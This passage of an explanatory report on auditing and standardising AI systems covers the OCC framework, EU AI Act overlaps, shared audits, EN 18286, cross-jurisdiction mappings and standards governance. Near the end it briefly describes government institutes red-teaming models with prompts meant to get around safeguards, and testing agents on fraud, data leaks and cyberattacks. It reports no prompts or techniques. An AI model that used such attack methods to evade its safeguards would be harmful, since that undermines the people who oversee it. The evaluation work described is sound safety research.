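The OCC (2026) partly filled this gap on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners. Its sixteen components include performance monitoring, testing, vendor risk and internal audit. Under the framework, the strength of a bank's controls may depend on what a failure could do, how much the system can do on its own and how closely people supervise it. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments could therefore need tighter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Other sectors could use this idea because it isn't specific to banks.

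The November framework is also guidance for examiners and sets no supervisory expectations for banks (Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners in September (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). Two banks that use the same AI product may therefore face different questions, even within one industry and country.

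### Avoiding duplicate checks in the EU

A company that puts AI into a regulated product in the EU can face two sets of requirements. The triage model, for instance, may fall under both medical device law and the AI Act. The original Act let such companies show compliance through the product's usual assessment procedure. The July 2026 regulation is meant to remove more of the overlap.

The European Union gave the Commission power to limit specific AI Act duties where product law gives equivalent protection. It does this through delegated acts, which are detailed rules the Commission adopts under powers granted by a law. Each delegated act must identify the products, duties and conditions, and may not reduce the level of protection. Medical device law already requires makers to monitor their products after sale, so the Commission might find that part of the AI Act's monitoring duty adds nothing.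 It would have more difficulty reaching that conclusion about the Act's detailed rules on bias in training data.

Two laws can both require monitoring while inspectors under one look for injuries and inspectors under the other look for discrimination. Before the Commission drops a duty because another law contains an equivalent one, it should check what inspectors under that law look for.

The regulation also lets an outside assessor use one application and one procedure to become a notified body under both the AI Act and a product law. This saves the assessor work and indirectly helps companies if more assessors become available. Machinery rules change the most because AI requirements for machinery now come through machinery law. The maker of a factory robot can deal mainly with one regime, though its inspectors will need to understand AI.

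None of these changes helps the hiring tool, which is high-risk because of its use and is not part of a regulated product. Tools that assess people's creditworthiness are in the same position, but the AI Act already lets a bank that provides its own high-risk system meet most of the Act's quality-management duty by following financial rules on internal governance. The bank must still meet the Act's requirements on risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reports.

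### The same language model in a hospital, a bank and a hiring office

Suppose the triage model, a bank's loan software and the retail chain's hiring tool all use the same rented language model. The language model turns nurses' notes into lists of symptoms, summarises loan applicants' documents and reads CVs. An auditor examines the model's vendor once and gives the same audit file to all three organisations.

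Sectors can share evidence about things the vendor controls. This could include the model's version history, its security tests, the vendor's rules for storing customers' data and its record of warning customers before a change. It could also include general reading tests, such as whether the model ever overlooks the word "no". A model that made that mistake would read "no fever" as "fever", "no missed payments" as "missed payments" and "no forklift licence" as "forklift licence".

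Each organisation has to collect other evidence itself:

| Question | Hospital | Bank | Hiring office |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does anyone know the result was right? | Doctor's diagnosis within 48 hours | Whether the borrower repays | Managers' judgement after interviews, made without seeing the ranking |
| When is the answer available? | Two days | A year or more | Several weeks |
| Who might get worse results? | Patients over eighty | People with irregular incomes | People who wrote their CVs without AI |
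| What do staff do with the output? | Nurses may ignore alerts | Loan officers may not open the original documents | Shop managers may call only the top five |
| What can a mistake cause? | An untreated infection | An unfair refusal or a bad loan | A lost chance of a job |

The shared file doesn't contain the missing answers for applicants the bank refuses or the shop never interviews, because the vendor has no contact with them either.

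General test results may also not apply to a particular organisation. Suppose the vendor's model makes mistakes in 1% of neatly typed documents, but Hospital A checks the model on 300 of its own notes and finds it made mistakes in 15, or 5%. Both results could be correct, because nurses write in a hurry and use abbreviations. The shared file should therefore state exactly what the auditor tested, so that an organisation with a different set-up knows which tests to repeat.

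### What sharing saves and what it can miss

Sharing an audit saves the most work when the part common to all the organisations is large. If the vendor's part takes 400 hours to audit and each organisation's own part takes 150, three organisations auditing separately would need 1,650 hours. Auditing the vendor's part once would cut this to 850. With 30 organisations, the average would be about 163 hours per organisation, but it could never fall below 150 because each organisation's own part must still be audited.

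Pooling reports can also expose a fault too rare for one customer to notice. If the model overlooks "no" in one document in 1,000, and each of the three organisations checks 300 documents a month, each has about a 26% chance of seeing the mistake that month. The chance that at least one of them sees it is 59%, and with ten such organisations it would be 95%. The same mistake at a hospital, a bank and a shop also suggests a problem with the model, whereas a single report could look like bad luck.

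Comparability is only a limited reason to use one audit across sectors. Auditors can fairly compare whether New York's agencies had inventories and reviews, but ranking a triage model against a hiring tool by error rate isn't useful because their errors have very different consequences. An average across sectors would be even less useful because it could hide a serious problem at the hospital.

Common criteria can also be shallow. An auditor can reasonably ask any organisation whether it measures accuracy, but a hospital could answer yes after comparing its alerts with billing codes. A general auditor might accept the resulting accuracy figure, while a sepsis specialist would raise the same objections as in the Epic dispute.

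A shared audit also makes everyone depend on the same auditor. Suppose three separate auditors each have a 60% chance of finding a serious fault in the language model. If they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. A single auditor with more time might do better than 60% but would need to be exceptionally thorough to match all three. Separate audits have this advantage only if whoever finds the fault tells the others, which competing companies may be reluctant to do.

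For most models, it seems sensible to audit the vendor's part once and let specialists from each sector add their own tests. Sector regulators should be able to question the shared auditor and ask for more tests. If thousands of organisations use a model, a second independent audit of the vendor's part would cost each of them little. A hospital that can afford only one kind of check should test the triage model on its own patients, because the vendor's other customers can't do that for it.

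## Aligning standards between jurisdictions

An audit that satisfies several industries in one country may count for nothing abroad. The triage model's supplier may have to explain its monitoring to an assessor in the EU, a regulator in the US and a hospital group in Singapore, all of whom use different rules. Governments and standards bodies try to reduce this repetition by aligning those rules, but they use the word "alignment" for four arrangements that save very different amounts of work:

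| Arrangement | What the jurisdictions share | Example | What the supplier still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Definitions | The AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's | Nearly everything, with fewer misunderstandings |
| Mapping | A table that matches items in two frameworks | NIST's framework and Singapore's AI Verify | Check each match and fill the gaps |
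| Identical standard | The full text of the requirements | ISO 13485, on quality management for medical devices, which both the EU and the US use | Show each authority that it follows the standard |
| Mutual recognition | Acceptance of each other's test results, audits or certificates | The Medical Device Single Audit Program | Little, for whatever the agreement covers |

### How a European standard gains legal effect

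Since 1985, many EU product laws have set only essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards. For AI, CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, which experts join through their national standards bodies. Its standards have no legal effect until the European Commission cites them in the Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, and according to the Commission, public authorities then have the burden of disproving compliance. Providers can comply in another way, but they must show that their approach meets the requirements.

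The first standard to complete the process for the AI Act was EN 18286, which sets out a quality management system for providers:

| Step | Who acts | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Commission | 2023, revised in 2025 |
| Drafting | JTC 21 | Draft ready in October 2025 |
| Enquiry | National bodies vote and comment; the public can comment through them | 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies | Closed on 11 June 2026 |
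| Publication | CEN and CENELEC | July 2026 |
| Review | Commission | Finished by October 2026 |
| Citation | Commission | 14 October 2026 |

Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* gives the enquiry dates, and a catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives the date of the vote. Digital Policy Alert records that CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July and that Implementing Decision 2026/2274 gave it legal effect in October. The standard supports the duty in Article 17 of the Act, which starts at the same time as the other high-risk rules, so providers of Annex III systems have almost fourteen months to put the standard into practice.

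The European Commission influences the standards throughout, although it does not write them. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission lists seven officials who follow JTC 21 as observers. They explain the law and point out problems, but they have no vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found faults in the drafts' level of detail and scope, and in how the standards fitted together.

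The Commission planned to base its final review on a checklist it had agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company. The last criterion does not suit EN 18286 well, because that standard covers quality management systems, which are mostly about how a company works.

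Member states and the European Parliament can object to a cited standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. If a standard fails the Commission's review, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" instead, though it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage.

### What EN 18286 asks for on monitoring

In EN 18286, quality means compliance with every requirement that the AI Act places on providers, so a company with an excellent product and happy customers could still fail to meet the standard. The enquiry draft covers most of the oversight cycle, with separate clauses on monitoring in operation, suppliers, changes to the system, post-market monitoring, serious incidents and failures to meet a requirement.

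Some of the draft's definitions are stricter than the ones they replace. ISO generally defines monitoring as determining the status of a system, process or activity. The draft adds that monitoring must be repeated and that its inputs must include measurements. A manager who looks at a triage model's dashboard once after release would arguably meet ISO's definition but not the draft's. The draft also treats any statement that a system has caused harm or breaks the rules as a complaint. If a rejected applicant emails the software company to say that its tool is unfair to women, the company has received a complaint, even if the applicant never filled in a form.

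The draft covers post-market monitoring in about two pages, which is enough to require a procedure but hardly enough to set thresholds for every kind of AI system. The triage supplier would still have to decide how many missed patients are too many, and an inspector who accepts that its procedures follow EN 18286 could object to the limit it chose.

### The standards still to come

The Commission requested standards in ten areas, and EN 18286 covers one of them. A provider that follows it gains a presumption for its quality management system but not for accuracy, human oversight or cybersecurity. The other standards were at different stages when reports last described them:

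| Area | Document | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry expected soon in November 2025; still under development in mid-2026 |
| Logging | prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Experts had agreed on a draft by autumn 2025, and the ballot was a few weeks away |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Draft |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Still to come when EN 18286 appeared |

CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the Commission pressed the committee in November 2025 to deliver its "long-overdue" work. CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the key standards available by the end of 2026. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, their announcement of the first one, says that the standard "changes everything", but this is an exaggeration because it covers only one area out of ten.

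A standard labelled "prEN" is a draft, and each draft carries a warning that it may change without notice and should not be referred to as a European Standard. A supplier that advertises compliance with prEN 18228 may have done useful work, but it gets no presumption of conformity. Anyone who relies on a standard should look for its exact number and year in the Official Journal.

Some AI standards are the same in Europe and elsewhere. Under the Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO, CEN can adopt an international standard in full. The AI Standards Hub's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* lists documents on bias and on machine learning systems that were adopted this way, and the logging standard is also a joint text. But in 2024 JTC 21 declined to develop two key standards, including one on risk, jointly with ISO and IEC, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation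 Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024).

The same standard can also have different legal effects in different jurisdictions. CEN's members, which include the standards bodies of the UK, Switzerland and Türkiye, normally adopt European standards unchanged as national ones. A British company can therefore buy EN 18286 as a British standard. Following it helps the company with EU authorities but creates no presumption under British law.

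### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, could not serve for Article 17. It found that the two management systems differ fundamentally in their purpose and in how they define risk.

ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and each organisation chooses its own objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Suppose a software company's hiring tool wrongly rejects 200 qualified people a year and none of them ever finds out. If the company's objectives are sales and a good reputation, the risk is small under ISO's definition. The Act's definition includes the harm to the 200 people who lost the chance of a job.

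The contrast is less sharp in practice because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an assessment of how AI affects people. But a certified organisation can leave out controls if it gives reasons, which a provider can't do with a legal duty.

Oddly, for the hiring tool, this means that the company's self-assessment under EN 18286 carries more legal weight in the EU than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which requires an outside auditor. A buyer might still reasonably find the outside audit more convincing. The two cover different things, so a careful buyer could ask for both.

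A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse its procedures for internal audits or document control when it prepares to comply with the EU AI Act. One annex to the enquiry draft of EN 18286 matches the draft's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, and another matches them to the Act. The company can use these annexes to look for legal duties that its certificate didn't cover, such as reporting serious incidents to an authority.

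### What a mapping can and can't do

Most alignment outside the EU takes the form of mappings. In October 2023, NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a mapping between the AI Risk Management Framework and AI Verify, Singapore's voluntary framework for testing AI systems. Singapore published another between AI Verify and ISO/IEC 42001 in 2024, and NIST hosts a mapping from its own framework to that standard.

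A mapping shows a company where to find related items in another framework, but those items may not be equivalent, because one may be broader or require stronger evidence. The mismatch can grow when mappings are chained. Suppose three frameworks each contain ten checks. Framework A includes eight of B's checks, and B includes eight of C's. A company that meets A can be sure of meeting only six of C's, because the two of B's checks that A lacks may both be among the eight that B shares with C.

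Mappings also go out of date. Those for NIST's framework refer to version 1.0, and NIST is drafting a successor. A useful mapping identifies the edition of each document and shows whether each row is a full or partial match.

### One duty in three places

A mapping between standards can obscure large differences in what they require, as with the duty to keep records and review performance. Suppose the software company sells its hiring tool in the EU and South Korea, and an American customer asks it to follow NIST's framework. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and its "high-impact" category includes AI for recruitment.

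| | EU AI Act | NIST AI RMF 1.0 | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding for hiring tools from December 2027 | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it | Binding |
| Records | The system must record events automatically throughout its life | The organisation decides what to record | The operator must keep documents that show its safety and reliability measures |
| Review | The provider must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life | The organisation monitors how the system works in use and sets how often to review its risk management | The operator must run a risk-management plan and have people supervise the system |
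| Convincing evidence | A log of each ranking with its date and model version, plus the analysis | A monitoring plan and results that fit the organisation's own assessment of risk | Dated documents that show each measure and who was responsible |

A simple mapping could mark "record-keeping" as matched across all three columns, even though an EU inspector would expect logs the software produced automatically and the Korean text requires documents about what the company did. If the company deleted its logs after 30 days but kept careful minutes of a monthly review, it might satisfy its American customer and partly meet the Korean duty. It would still break the EU rule that providers keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

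Keeping logs for six months without reading them would meet the EU's retention period but not its duty to analyse performance, and the logs would not document any safety measure for a Korean official.

A Korean document that names the manager responsible for "human supervision" shows that someone has the job, but for the EU, the company would also need evidence that its design lets shop managers understand and overrule a ranking. Neither proves that the managers actually do so in the half hour they have for forty applications, though the override logs would help show whether they do.

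The company could build one evidence file that meets the strictest requirement for each part: automatic logs, a regular analysis of them, and a signed note of what the company decided. This approach is less sensible for retention periods, because applicants' personal data become a liability if the company keeps them longer than it needs. It could delete the CVs earlier and keep the scores, versions and dates, as long as it can still investigate a complaint.

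### Reporting on the G7's code

The G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, through the Hiroshima process. In February 2025 the OECD opened a common questionnaire on how organisations apply the code, and the first twenty sets of answers appeared that spring. The answers cover, for example, how developers identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents.

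A common questionnaire means companies do not have to answer a slightly different one for each government, and readers can compare their answers. But the OECD does not verify the answers. Two developers could both report that outside experts attack their models before release, even if one hired three people for an afternoon and the other hired thirty for two months. An auditor would still have to check whether the answers describe similar work.

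### Joint tests by government institutes

Governments have also tried running the same tests together. An international network of government AI institutes began in 2024 and includes members from the US, the UK, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Kenya. In 2025, Singapore led an exercise in which institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on five subjects, including privacy, violent crime and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Both people and a language model graded the answers.

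The models' safeguards varied in effectiveness by language and type of harm. The automatic grader's reliability varied too, which makes the scores hard to compare. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of prompts in both English and Kiswahili. If the grader detects 95% of them in English but only 70% in Kiswahili, the reported rates will be 9.5% and 7%, and the model will look safer in Kiswahili. The institutes concluded that such tests need translations that suit the local culture, better checks on the grader's instructions and clearer guidelines for human graders.

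A later exercise tested AI agents on leaking sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. The institutes focused on how to run such tests rather than on which model did best. This was wise because laboratories can get very different results from the same agent by choosing different settings. For example, if an agent has a 20% chance of completing an attack on each independent attempt, a laboratory that allows one attempt will report a 20% success rate, while one that allows ten will report 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

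These exercises may be the most useful preparation for mutual recognition, because a regulator has little reason to accept a foreign test if its own laboratory would get a different result when testing the same model. They don't produce certificates, and no country has to accept another's results.

### Accepting each other's audits

The Medical Device Single Audit Program is an example of recognition. It lets regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the US use a single audit of a manufacturer's quality management system. The FDA accepts the audit reports in place of its own routine inspections. Each country still decides whether to allow a device on its market, so the triage supplier could avoid several inspections but would still have to apply in each country.

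The AI Act similarly allows a foreign assessment body to do the work of a notified body if the EU has an agreement with its country and the body meets equivalent requirements. This could help the triage supplier but would do little for the hiring tool, whose provider has no outside certificate to recognise.

Recognition works best for evidence that doesn't depend on local conditions. An auditor in Tokyo can check whether a supplier investigates complaints within its own deadline, and a regulator in Ottawa can use the finding. The triage model's share of correct alerts differs even between Hospitals A and B, so no agreement between governments can make that figure transferable in the same way.

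### Who writes the standards

A cited standard affects people who have never heard of JTC 21, such as the applicants a hiring tool rejects. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards and that the public could not find out who employed the experts.

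The Commission replied that industry's role was reasonable, because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of the result. It also cited a March 2025 questionnaire, according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because "independent" experts may include consultants who have not disclosed their clients, and a count of members does not measure influence. If 60 of 100 experts came from outside industry and each attended two of ten meetings, while the 40 from industry each attended eight, industry would account for 73% of attendances.

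Money affects who can attend standards meetings. On average, the EU gives €1.37 million a year to ANEC, which represents consumers, and €366,000 to the trade unions' confederation for their work on standards of all kinds. Small businesses and civil society have had some influence on the AI standards. An organisation for small companies leads the working group behind EN 18286, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC's experts took part from the beginning. Such organisations can comment on a draft, but the national bodies decide. KAN (2025), a German body that works on occupational safety standards, supports giving them stronger voting rights and free participation.

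The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that standards bodies should not settle matters such as the definition of fundamental rights. This is persuasive for deciding which definition of fairness a hiring tool must meet, since engineers have no special authority to make that choice, but less so for deciding the format of a log file. However, a standards body can settle the first kind of question by accident, for example by specifying a single fairness test because it is the easiest to reproduce.

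### The Ombudsman's decision on openness

CEN and CENELEC share their working documents only with the organisations that cooperate in the work. Their code of conduct forbids participants who pass on information from meetings to reveal who else took part. Their internal platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs the expert. In 2024 the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards. The Commission accepts that it must disclose cited standards, which now include EN 18286, but argues that the ruling does not cover drafts or minutes because they have no legal effect.

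In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more transparency. Her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), was announced two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). She found no maladministration, concluding that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that its review of finished standards was meaningful. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make those bodies more open, and suggested ways to do so, but her suggestions don't bind the Commission.

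The Commission's best argument against stricter rules is that applying its own expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to JTC 21 would exclude people who work for AI providers, and the committee would lose much of its expertise. But CEN and CENELEC could publish each expert's employer and main clients without excluding anyone. This would not give away the text that the national bodies sell, and it would let outsiders check the claim that industry is a minority.

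### Speed and the formal vote

An open process takes time, and the AI standards were already late, so in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures. Under these measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups could still comment on the drafts before the public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, the standard could skip the formal vote, and any comments would have to wait for the next version.

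This shortcut is risky. Suppose a patients' group points out during the enquiry that a required test cannot detect errors in patients over eighty. The committee could normally correct the test before the vote, but the shortcut could allow the faulty version to be published. If the Commission then cited it, suppliers could rely on it until a new version appeared. The Commission's review might catch the fault, but the Commission says it is not allowed to interfere with technical content as long as a standard meets the legal objectives.

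EN 18286 seems not to have used the shortcut of skipping the formal vote, since the catalogue shows one. The vote closed 140 days after the enquiry ended, so skipping it would have saved roughly that long at most. The European Union has since postponed the high-risk rules, so saving a few months matters less now than it did when CEN and CENELEC made their decision. There is a good case for holding the vote on drafts that have not yet finished their enquiry.

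The Commission wants to speed up the development of all European standards, and its October 2026 proposal would cut the average time from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would also set clearer deadlines, clarify when the Commission may use common specifications and make more use of specifications from outside the official European bodies. Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026) reports that OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology, welcomed the proposal. Four years is still a long time for a standard that names a particular test of a language model, so test methods would still need to be kept separate from stable requirements.

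### Does alignment weaken the rules?

Seeking agreement across many countries may also produce weak requirements. Some countries will resist a loose limit on errors because their own rules are strict, and others will resist a strict limit because their companies would struggle to meet it. The easiest compromise is to replace the numerical limit with a requirement for an "appropriate" level. Every country can accept that wording, but it has very little effect on how often a triage model misses a patient.

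The EU refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17, which shows that a jurisdiction can decline an international standard that doesn't meet its law. As a result, a company that sells worldwide now has two management standards to follow, and the extra work will be harder for a small company than a large one. Common standards can also introduce requirements where there were none, since a country without AI experts can adopt a standard that took others years to write.

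Whether a weak standard does harm depends on its legal effect. If countries treat it as a minimum, each can add stricter rules. The EU's presumption of conformity makes it work more like a maximum, because a provider that follows the cited standard can answer stricter demands by pointing to it, and an authority then has to prove that following the standard is not enough. A vague standard is therefore more dangerous once the Official Journal cites it than while it is only voluntary advice.
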